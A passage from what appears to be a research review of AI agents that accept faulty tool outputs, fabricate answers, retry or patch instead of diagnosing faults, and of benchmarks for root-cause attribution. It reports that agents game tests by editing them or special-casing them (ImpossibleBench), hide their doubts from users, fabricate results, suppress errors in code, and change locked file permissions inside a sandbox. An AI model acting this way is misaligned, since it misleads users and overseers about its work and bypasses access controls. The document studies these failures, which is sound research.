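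| Tool | Task | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| A second model that summarizes documents | Summaries of papers and novels | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs code | 300 arithmetic problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The adoption rate for web search doesn't by itself show poor judgment, because people use search engines to find out things they don't know. The override rate includes questions whose answers change, such as who holds an office, and for those a model may reasonably assume that its memory is out of date. But the override rate was above 50% even for questions whose answers never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered search results.

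The agents couldn't have corrected their answers by searching again, because Yang and colleagues altered every set of results to support the false answer. Errors on the arithmetic problems are harder to excuse. GPT-5.4 mini solved 93% of the problems without running code, but it got about half of those wrong when the program returned a wrong answer.

When search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the German chancellor, agents adopted it only 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and implausible numbers 36.9% of the time. The agents seem to have checked whether an answer was the right kind of thing more reliably than whether it was true.

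In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of wrong arithmetic results when they came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied them. Trust in the source may not explain the whole gap, because the two setups also differed in other ways, including which tools the agent could use. With web search, agents adopted wrong results at almost the same rate from either source.

#### A contradiction

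Sometimes an agent can tell that a result is wrong from its content alone. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. They ran each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault, each either loud or silent and either temporary or permanent. They told a language model to write silent faults that common sense or basic logic would be enough to detect. Examples include a negative price, a count of 10 next to an empty list, and a confirmed booking without a booking number.

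The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the nine models completed. The silent fault was temporary, so calling the tool again would have returned the correct result.

| Model | No fault | Silent fault | Silent fault, with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 5.8 | 27.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 8.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
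| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 3.3 | 9.5 |

The warning said that tools might return unexpected data, asked the agent to consider whether each result made sense, and allowed it to stop if a step was impossible. It helped Gemini a lot but didn't help MiniMax. Even with the warning, agents recovered from 81% of temporary loud faults but about 28% of temporary silent ones. Across temporary and permanent faults, the gap between loud and silent faults averaged 37 percentage points.

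The standard prompt may partly explain the very low scores without the warning. It told agents to complete every part of the task and never to replace a tool's result with their own knowledge. An agent that followed this literally had little room to object to a negative price, although it could still have called the tool again.

#### A second source

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models using 167 points from nine recorded e-commerce workflows. They replayed a workflow up to one of these points, gave the agent a correct value, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure, and then let it continue on its own. The agent could always get the correct value by calling the original tool again in the same way.

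The models completed 72–83% of the tasks when given the correct value, 51–56% after an obvious failure, and 28–40% after a silent error. They noticed only 21–34% of the silent errors. Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the agent identified the problem and tried to address it, so these rates aren't comparable with Kraishan's.

Agents called the original tool again in about 10% of silent-error runs. When agents had noticed the error, 66% of the runs in which they called the tool again succeeded, compared with 39% of the runs in which they didn't. Some runs failed despite the new call, partly because some agents got the right information and then altered it or added claims of their own.

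Agents also noticed some kinds of error more often than others. They caught 34% of numbers shifted into a neighboring range, but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. In one example, a profiling tool labels a fan of local football as interested in "blockchain" because one video the fan watched mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens. The label is plausible on its own, so an agent can recognize the mistake only by remembering what the person watches.

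The researchers also added a step in which the model had to consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. All three models tested noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, so a separate step may work better than Kraishan's one-line reminder. But final success rose only modestly, and it did not rise at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

These agents started from a history that a fixed workflow had produced. They might have been more suspicious of results from calls they had chosen themselves.

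### Doubts that never reach the user

In some of these runs, the agent noticed the error but did not tell the user. Yang and colleagues looked at runs in which an agent had adopted false content from web search or code. The agent warned the user in only 4.2% of final answers, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer, a model that warned users unusually often.

The models often expressed far more doubt in their reasoning than in these answers. When two Qwen3 reasoning models gave a wrong result from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and included the correct value in 73% and 64%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 63% of its available reasoning summaries for web search, but none of the corresponding answers contained a warning. GPT-5.4 mini and nano mentioned conflicts much less often, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may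 omit such mentions.

Yang and colleagues' tests complicate Kraishan's finding about reasoning models. The thinking versions of two Qwen3 models adopted less false content than the ordinary versions with all three tools. On the arithmetic problems, for example, the larger model's rate was 19% with thinking and 38% without. Reasoning may help a model resist a wrong value even if the model's messages mention the problem less often. But the two studies used different tasks and model versions, so this is only one possible explanation.

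Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models just after the code tool had returned a result. The classifiers distinguished correct results from altered ones almost perfectly. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about the error, but this doesn't show that the models used it or could have put it into words. Half of the altered results had the wrong sign, which may have made them easier to detect.

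### What a fault-injection test can prove

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, object to a common reading of such tests. If an agent relies on a false value, it may seem to have ignored the evidence. But perhaps it hadn't seen any. Let $T_E$ be the step at which the agent has received enough evidence to refute the value, and $T_S$ the step at which it first uses the value. Only runs with

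$$T_E < T_S$$

can show that an agent relied on a value despite evidence against it.

One of their faults illustrates the problem. An airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a flight, but the reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. The main analysis covers 141 runs with five models: DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Their published counts and percentages give this breakdown:

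| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterward | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 runs. They had already seen the evidence against it in only 17 of those runs, and in the other 84 they hadn't looked in time. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never read the reservation and relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs.

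These habits depended on the interface. In a separate comparison of 115 pairs of runs, He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation. The agent then saw the evidence in time in none of the runs, down from 54, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. How often an agent relies on false data can therefore depend as much on the test's design as on the model's judgment.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain away the main finding, because agents also relied on wrong data when the same tool result contained evidence of the error. In one such fault, the tool gave a return date that was too early, and the result included the outbound flight that contradicted it. Agents used the false date in all 149 runs. When a result gave the wrong payment type but kept the identifier that revealed the right one, agents relied on the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs.

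The other studies differ in how well they answer the objection. ToolMaze answers it fairly well, because its silent faults were meant to be recognizable without outside information. The Qwen3 models that wrote down the correct value and then reported the wrong one clearly had evidence too. In RITE, agents could often have found the evidence with one more call, so many of the failures there came from not checking. Nobody established which altered values an agent could have recognized in Kraishan's study, so its results can't be used to separate these possibilities.

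An agent that rechecked every result would be slow and expensive, but failing to check a result before making a large payment is still a weakness. A fair test would have to specify which results the agent should check.

### Stronger models

The six models in Kraishan's experiment are the weakest and oldest in the main 2026 comparisons, so its 58.8% detection rate may well understate how often current agents notice wrong data. The other studies included stronger models and still found large effects. Yang and colleagues ran part of the web search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the false answer about half the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%. They did better than the original 14 models did on average, though on a smaller set of questions.

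In RITE, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept just over half of their normal success rate after a silent error, compared with an average of 39% for the eight open-weight models. Size alone didn't explain the difference, since Qwen3.5-397B kept 40%, about the same as the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

Zhu and colleagues measured more directly how recovery varies with model size, using six open-weight models. For each tenfold increase in size, the success rate on tasks without faults rose by about 18 points, but the recovery rate rose by only about 5. Six models from several developers are weak evidence of a trend, and the recovery figure includes faults that came with an error message. Still, the result suggests that performance on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how well a model handles bad data.

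None of these experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, the two best agents in the Treasury benchmark. The nearest evidence comes from that benchmark's misprinted tables, where even Claude Opus 5.5 once gave a misprinted figure as its answer after working out the correct total.

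## What agents do instead of checking the source: retry, work around or invent

When the payment in the supplier run failed, the agent sent it again and then converted the amount to yen. Either response would have been right for some other problem. Agents don't always state what they think went wrong, but each response works only if the failure has certain causes.

| Response | Cause it assumes | Example from the supplier run |
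|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | A temporary fault | Send the same payment again |
| Vary the call | A badly written request | Send it with a different payment reference |
| Use another route | A broken tool, with the same information available elsewhere | Search the register by company name |
| Patch the value | A correct value in the wrong form | Convert the euros into yen |
| Report the problem | A fault the agent can't or shouldn't fix | Tell the user that the account accepts only yen |
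| Go back to the data | A wrong result at an earlier step | Reread the scan |

Only the last response targets the misread code. Searching by company name would have corrected it by luck, and reporting the failure might have led a person to it. An agent can also invent a result without considering why the step failed, because the run then no longer depends on that step.

Repeating a call is cheap and gives the agent some information. Suppose one fault in three is temporary, and each retry of a temporary fault succeeds with probability 1/2. After $k$ failed retries, the chance that the fault is temporary is

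$$\frac{\tfrac13 \cdot 2^{-k}}{\tfrac13 \cdot 2^{-k} + \tfrac23} = \frac{1}{1+2^{k+1}}.$$

The chance that retrying can fix the error is 1/3 before any retry, 1/5 after one failed retry and 1/17 after three, so a first retry is sensible but a fourth is very unlikely to work. If the error message identifies the fault, the agent can tell sooner whether retrying will help.

### Thirty tasks and nine kinds of fault

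Kaynar and colleagues used the same proportions in RetryRealistic, their test environment for broken tools. Three of its nine faults are temporary, and each retry has a 50% chance of success. The other six persist no matter how often the agent retries. Two of these look like successes, because the tool returns truncated, distorted or malformed data without an error.

The agents worked with real files, permissions and databases inside a sandbox. The minimum number of tool calls needed for each of the 30 tasks ranged from two to seven. Every task had a known answer, and the researchers built in an alternative route to it. Four models attempted each task three times under every fault that applied to it, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared the final answers with the known ones and counted a run as an honest failure if the agent reported a problem or gave no result.

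| Agent | Fabrication (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| All four | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek. These figures cover only runs with tool faults, so the Llama models' low scores may partly reflect tasks they couldn't have done even with working tools.

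| Fault | Fabrication (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or distorted data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout (temporary) | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error (temporary) | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
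| File or record not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Database locked (temporary) | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Every agent fabricated most often when its data was truncated or distorted. The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the effect, because it includes the 84 runs in which the fault was triggered but left the data unchanged. If all the fabrications occurred in runs with altered data, the rate in those runs was about 56%. Agents that lacked permission to read the file rarely succeeded, probably because the lock applied to every tool that tried to read it, but most admitted the failure.

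Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. Support for this ranking is modest, since the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Most of the variation comes from elsewhere, such as the task or chance.

### The same fault with a different reply

A denied permission and a truncated file differ in more than their content, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they varied only the reply and kept the tool, the moment of failure and its persistence the same.

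| Reply from the tool | Fabrication (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2 | 22.8 | 42.0 |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| Statement that the data is unavailable | 16.0 | 23.5 | 60.5 |

The rate of honest failures hardly changed, so a clear refusal mainly replaced fabrications with correct answers. Agents apparently looked for another route after a refusal, but saw no reason to when they received plausible partial data. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell only from 37% to 33%, so it often made up an answer even when told that the data was unavailable.

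This experiment is the best evidence that silent ingestion, the unquestioned acceptance of faulty data, leads to fabrication. The agents' behavior is also consistent with this. The two faults that damage data fired in 609 runs, though they didn't always have an effect. In 554 of those runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of the 554 ended in fabrication. Repeating the call wouldn't have repaired the data, so the agent had to doubt the result and try something else.

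### Whether failed retries lead to invention

Kaynar and colleagues found that, when faults were persistent, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times invented an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. One might expect the opposite, since repeated failures fill an agent's context with errors and use up its steps.

Some of this gap comes from the way the comparison counts retries. A call that returns truncated data doesn't visibly fail, so runs with this fault fall mostly into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. Without the two faults that damage data, that group's rate would be roughly 14%, judging by the published shares. For denied permissions and missing logins, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however many times agents retried. These results are evidence against the idea that failed retries cause fabrication,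 but they don't show that retrying prevents it. Agents that retried three or more times also found the right answer less often, in 10.9% of runs compared with 45.1% for the low-retry group.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The study covered 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, by seven models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents fabricated success in 26% of the runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the step from which the run never recovered. Zhao and colleagues therefore see fabrication as a response to failure. But they identified that step in hindsight, and a run can't recover if the agent fakes a result and stops, so part of the pattern follows from the definition. They also counted fake evidence of finished work, which is different from a wrong total calculated in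 good faith from half a table, and agents may well do both for different reasons.

### Reasoning, honesty and a locked file

The agents in RetryRealistic normally write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. It rose for every model and every fault, and with truncated data it went from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. Writing out their reasoning seems to have helped agents doubt bad data, but it didn't help them find the right answer more often.

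This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts, but the two experiments measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues turned written reasoning on and off in the same agents and graded the final answers. Kraishan compared separate models and counted only the doubts they mentioned in their next message, not any they resolved in hidden thinking. Reasoning did not improve recovery in either study.

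Another possible explanation is that reasoning models don't always reason when the bad data arrives. In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) inspected planning agents with a thinking mode and found that the agents did all their thinking on the first turn, before any tool had returned a result. If Kraishan's reasoning models behaved the same way, their extra thinking came too early to catch a wrong value. No experiment has tested this, but the two findings don't have to conflict.

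Kaynar and colleagues also told the agents to report unavailable data and never fabricate a value. This lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% and barely affected correct answers. The instruction helped most when the tool returned an error. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% for denied permissions, but went from 38% to 40% for truncated data, where an agent can mistake part of a table for the whole and not recognize that the instruction applies.

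In the last of these experiments, the sandbox let agents change the permissions of a locked file, which it normally prevented. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the 24 affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. DeepSeek-V4 fixed the cause instead of working around it, but this was right only because the lock was part of the test. Outside a sandbox, someone may have locked the file to keep the agent out.

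### Reading the log before trying again

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used situations from real work to test whether agents look for a cause before they act. They searched 252,557 recorded sessions of two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, for moments when the deployed model had behaved badly. They cut each record just before the bad decision and asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, for the next turn. Three models graded the responses. The table shows some of the average pass rates.

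| What the agent should do | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Use errors, stack traces or logs already available | 52.7 |
| Apply the fix given in an error message | 40.9 |
| Recognize a failure caused by its own changes | 39.0 |
| Change its approach after repeated failures | 25.0 |
| Reread a file after an edit conflict | 14.2 |
| Preserve permissions and security checks | 11.3 |
| Request a failed job's log before changing or retrying anything | 0.6 |

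The models did much better when they were given the relevant information than when they had to fetch it. This suggests that agents may struggle with errors like the misread supplier code, where they have to open the scan again.

Min and colleagues chose moments at which another model had already gone wrong, so these are not failure rates for ordinary work. The grading was also strict. Across all the tests, 57.0% of the failed responses avoided the bad behavior but didn't handle the situation well enough to pass. Only the next turn counted, so an agent that would have opened the log one turn later still failed.

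Agents can also get stuck because of what is already in their history. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze runs at risky moments and asked models from 2024 and 2025 for the next action. They counted an action as hallucinated if it contradicted the task, the history or the current state of the environment. Depending on the model, 21% to 59% of next actions were hallucinated after a history of repetitive actions, and 7% to 40% after errors that the environment had clearly reported.

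The rate was 21% to 56% when an earlier action hadn't had the expected effect. In one case, an agent tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and Mike Chen's chat stayed open. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. The percentages are approximate because the grading model's judgments matched those of human reviewers only about 76% of the time.

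It is less clear how often agents fall into simple retry loops. In *PIVOT*, Zhang and colleagues call these loops the most common failure pattern to justify a design choice, but they don't measure them. In Kraishan's tests, agents rarely repeated the same call with identical arguments. Zhao and colleagues looked at what the agent mostly did in failed runs once the run could no longer recover. In 15% of these runs, the agent kept repeating the same approach. In 24%, it tried to repair the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps.

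In one example, an agent had to create a shared folder at a particular location. Its first command failed with the message "sudo: not found", which means only that sudo, a program for running commands as an administrator, wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder inside its home directory instead. It then checked the folder's access rules and found them correct, but the folder was in the wrong place.

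### Workarounds in code

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents make a failing test pass by tampering with it instead of fixing the program. They changed tests to contradict the written task and told the agents to follow the written task. A correct program would fail these tests, so any pass counted as cheating. The right response was to report the fault in the tests the agents had received.

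GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, when each task's tests contained one wrong expected value. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected value, or redefined the comparison so that any two values counted as equal. Newer models may behave differently.

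Other workarounds don't involve tests. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that had to order goods only from American vendors but filtered the vendors by name instead of by address. Such code can run without an error and still select the wrong companies.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, looked for code that hides failures, for example by catching an error and reporting success anyway. He used an automated scanner to compare 955 files attributed to AI agents with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. The scanner flagged 263 cases of suppressed errors in the AI files and 185 in the human ones, which suggests that agents suppress errors more often than people do. It found about as many scattered fallbacks, which let a program continue with reduced function, in the AI files (33) as in the human ones (35). Parris designed the scanner to look for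 a pattern he already suspected, and some of the code it flags may be harmless.

Tests often don't run this kind of code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 sets of code changes submitted by five coding agents. Tests missed error handling most consistently, with miss rates of up to 86.0% in Java and 81.0% in Python.

Agents also tend to stop once their own tests pass. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents built software features in stages, and 73.8% of the stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% pass rate across all stages. Mistakes that an agent misses can then become the basis for later work, as happened in the chains of twenty programming requests in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026).

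### Why agents retry and patch

Researchers have proposed or hinted at several explanations, with very different amounts of evidence.

| Explanation | Status | Evidence that is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells the agent to keep going | Tested, for cheating on programming tests | The effect on searches for an earlier error |
| Agents ignore information they already have | Consistent with the data, and partly tested | A test that changes only whether the agent rereads the information |
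| The latest error message stands out most | Consistent with the data | The same failure with a more or less prominent message |
| Training rewards finished tasks | Conjectured | The same model before and after such training |
| Rereading costs time and tokens | Conjectured | The same task with cheap and expensive rereading |

Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on short programming tasks from 92% to 1% by changing only the prompt's wording. When they just removed the request to "pass all tests", GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest version told the agents to question the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw. Wording mattered less on the harder SWE-bench tasks, but an option to hand the task to a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

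Some agents may patch a symptom because they don't see stopping as an acceptable outcome. Kraishan, for example, instructed agents to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. Every agent in that study got this instruction, so its effect there is unknown. Repeated failure also seems to add some pressure to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback, average cheating rose from 33% to 38%.

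The evidence on error messages is indirect. Kraishan's agents noticed faults much more often when they came with an explicit error, and the experiment with different replies shows that what a failed call returns affects what agents do next. *OmniCode* (2026) suggests that a coding agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled to trace errors back through chains of function calls. But all of this could also happen because the agent has no sign that an earlier step went wrong. The models in TraceDance usually failed to apply a fix that the latest message spelled out, so agents don't simply follow that message either.

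Training is a plausible but untested explanation for this behavior. Parris suggests that human raters punish a crash more than a quietly wrong result, so models learn to avoid crashes. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on chat conversations teaches models to fill gaps with guesses, for instance by clicking a button that isn't there. The cheating rates in ImpossibleBench don't settle whether training is the cause, because more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

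Agents may avoid rereading a long document because of the extra work, but none of these studies varied how much work rereading took. A shortage of steps doesn't seem to explain the results in RetryRealistic, since agents in the version with a monitoring program used an average of 11 of their 20 allowed steps. Models could still have learned during training to save steps.

The clearest cases of ignored information come from *PIVOT*. Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to check 112 failed travel plans for conflicts with the user's request and the tool results, and found conflicts in 27. In all 27, the agent had already retrieved the correct value but wrote a wrong one when assembling the final plan. The models used no thinking tokens in 99.2% of these final steps, but a larger thinking budget did not consistently improve results. Removing a stage in which the model checked its finished plan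 lowered scores by 13.3 points on average. That stage also made the model reread the request, so the benefit may not come from additional thinking alone.

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive errors in their failed runs to information that was available but that the agent ignored, forgot or misread. Successful and failed runs contained error signals about equally often, but agents responded in time to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this difference may arise because agents in many failed runs had little time to respond. A median of one step separated the decisive error from the point of no recovery.

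Ignored information can't explain the supplier run, because the correct code was never in the prompt.

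## How well models find the root cause in a finished trace

Finding the source of an error should be easier after a run ends, because the whole trace is available and the run is known to have failed. In failure attribution, a model receives the trace of a failed run and the user's task, sometimes with the correct answer. It has to name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error happened, usually with a short reason.

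Researchers then compare the model's answer with labels from human annotators. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. Some benchmarks also give credit for a step close to the right one. A good agent-level score can mean very little. The supplier run has only one agent, so a model that wrongly picked the currency conversion would still be scored as correct at the agent level.

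### The first benchmark

Much of this research builds on Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 with their definition of the root-cause step. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the runs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles its team of agents automatically, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team.

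In the original tests, a model that read the whole trace at once named the right agent about 55% of the time. It named the right step in only 5% of the Magentic-One runs and 12.5% of the CaptainAgent runs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, repeated the test and found that the model often miscounted the steps. Depending on the type of run, 14% or 21% of its answers named a step number that didn't exist. They first numbered the steps in the trace, then added the rules that the human annotators had followed. The table shows the resulting step-level accuracy in percent.

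| Who chose the step | Magentic-One runs | CaptainAgent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, original prompt | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps | 20.7 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps and annotators' rules | 23.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5, numbered steps and annotators' rules | 23.6 | 45.8 |

With the original prompt, GPT-4o did worse than chance on the CaptainAgent runs. Numbering the steps more than doubled its score, so the well-known low early scores partly reflected trouble counting steps. GPT-5 still missed the right step in more than half of the runs, even though the prompt included the correct answer to the task.

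### Results in late 2026

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broad comparison in which its own method came first on all four benchmarks. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on much longer runs, and the paper's own method, RCTA, again came first. Both studies included the same simple baseline, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash reads the whole trace at once. The table gives step-level accuracy in percent.

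| Benchmark | Origin of the errors | Runs | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | Natural | 124 | 22 | 45 (ReCast) |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Natural | 58 | 10 | 33 (ReCast) |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | Natural | 85 | 13 | 36 (ReCast) |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Natural | 90 | 10 | 27 (ReCast) |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 1,140 | 8 | 24 (RCTA) |
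| AFTraj-2K | Natural and injected | 163 | 30 | 84 (ReCast) |
| Who&When Pro | Injected | 1,251 | 26 | 91 (ReCast) |

When agents fail on their own, the best methods find the exact step that caused the failure in a quarter to a little under half of the runs. The two high scores come from benchmarks where researchers inserted the errors. ReCast's lead is also unclear, because GPT-5 with the improved prompt scored about the same on the CaptainAgent runs of Who&When. GPT-5 had the correct answers in that test, though Ma and colleagues found similar results without them.

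LongRCA Bench is probably the best guide to long tool pipelines. Its runs average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, and a median of 48 steps follow the root cause. In one run, an agent planning a trip read nightly lodging prices as prices for two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget for food and activities but did not correct the lodging total. A reader who sees that correction might well assume the rest of the budget is right.

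Stronger models helped somewhat. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step 17.0% of the time by reading the whole trace, and 30.0% with RCTA. Kimi K3 with RCTA scored highest, at 31.5%.

### Why the visible failure is a poor guide

For AgentTether, a system for repairing failed runs, Zhao and colleagues examined 83 banking tasks that a Qwen3.7-max agent had failed. The benchmark lists the actions each task requires, so they took the cause to be the earliest required action that the agent got wrong or skipped. They found such an action in 78 of the runs. The other five had only communication errors.

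The root cause came a median of four required steps before the final failure, and as many as 26. In 62 of the 78 runs (79%), it was at an earlier step than the final failure. Always choosing the last required step as the cause would therefore have been correct in at most 16 runs.

Looking for the part of the trace with the most errors doesn't work much better, because the more damage an early error does, the more suspicious the later steps look. After the first wrong action, agents violated another 3.2 requirements on average. In the supplier run, steps 3 to 6 contain two rejections, a needless conversion and a payment to a stranger, while step 1 contains a line of text with no obvious error.

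These figures are limited because the earliest violation comes before all the others by definition, and some of the later ones may be separate mistakes rather than consequences of it. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model reading the plain trace would fall into these traps, but they didn't test this.

*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) tested an old model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, on 550 artificial traces. GPT-4 found the cause in 377 of them. In 82 of its 173 mistakes (47.4%), it named the step where the error appeared instead of the cause. In one trace, a coding agent wrote `=` instead of `==` at step 3, the tests failed at step 5, and GPT-4 named step 5 as the cause.

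This was its most common mistake, but it occurred in only 15% of all traces. The prompt may also have encouraged it, since the instruction was to find the earliest cause but the prompt named the step that had failed. Current models could behave quite differently.

### Following the data backward

Wang's method, AgentTrace, avoids this mistake by starting from the visible error and working backward. It builds a graph in which each action is a node. One kind of link joins consecutive actions by the same agent, another joins a message to its recipient, and a third joins an action that produces a value to one that uses it. AgentTrace collects every action that leads to the error, up to ten links back, and then ranks these candidates.

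In the supplier run, the rejected payment used an account number from the register, and the register lookup used the code from the OCR output. The program can rule out steps 4 to 6 because nothing in step 3 depends on them. Besides the payment itself, the lookup and the OCR step remain as candidates, and the program still has to choose between them.

AgentTrace chooses with a weighted score,

$$\text{score}(v) = 0.70\,F_{\text{position}} + 0.20\,F_{\text{structure}} + 0.05\,F_{\text{content}} + 0.03\,F_{\text{flow}} + 0.02\,F_{\text{confidence}},$$

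where each $F$ averages several features of action $v$. It put the right step first in 94.9% of the traces, far ahead of GPT-4's 68.5%, and took about a tenth of a second per trace.

That score probably wouldn't hold on natural failures, which Wang didn't test. A program generated each trace from a template for a successful run of 8 to 15 actions, inserted one error, and changed the later steps to match. It placed 60% of the errors at step 2 or 3. The position features alone identified 87.3% of the causes, while the content features, such as error keywords, identified 28.7%. Wang set the weights using another 50 scenarios.

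The published formula doesn't explain why position works so well. Two of its four position features are the step's place in the trace and one minus that place. After the formula rescales both to run from 0 to 1, they add up to 1 for every step, so together they can't distinguish one step from another. The other two, the distance to the error and the depth in the graph, also cancel out in a simple chain. Position may work because the code differs from the published formula, or because the generator lays out its graphs in a way that reveals the error.

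Wang argues that early planning mistakes matter most in deployed systems. That's plausible, but natural errors don't reliably occur at the same step. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, always blaming the first step was right in 16% of the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When and 2% of the Magentic-One runs.

Other methods that follow dependencies have had mixed results on natural failures. FALAT labels the links between decisions, tool outputs and messages to tell whether a step introduced an error or inherited it. It came last on LongRCA Bench with DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 2.8%, but reached 18.0% on the smaller subset with Kimi K3. CHIEF, in which a model builds a graph of causes from the log, came second on Who&When, with 40% on the CaptainAgent runs and 24% on the others. Most traces don't record where each value came from, so these methods need a model that can work it out.

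RCTA takes a simpler approach to long traces:

1. A model summarizes the trace in segments and lists suspicious steps in each.
2. The program fetches the original text of those steps.
3. Where possible, it adds the instruction that the acting agent had received from another agent.
4. The model decides whether the error was already in the instruction or first arose when the agent carried it out.

It isn't clear which of these parts matters most. Removing any of them lowered the score, but none of the drops was statistically significant. And including the right step among the candidates didn't guarantee that the model would choose it.

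### Checking steps against rules

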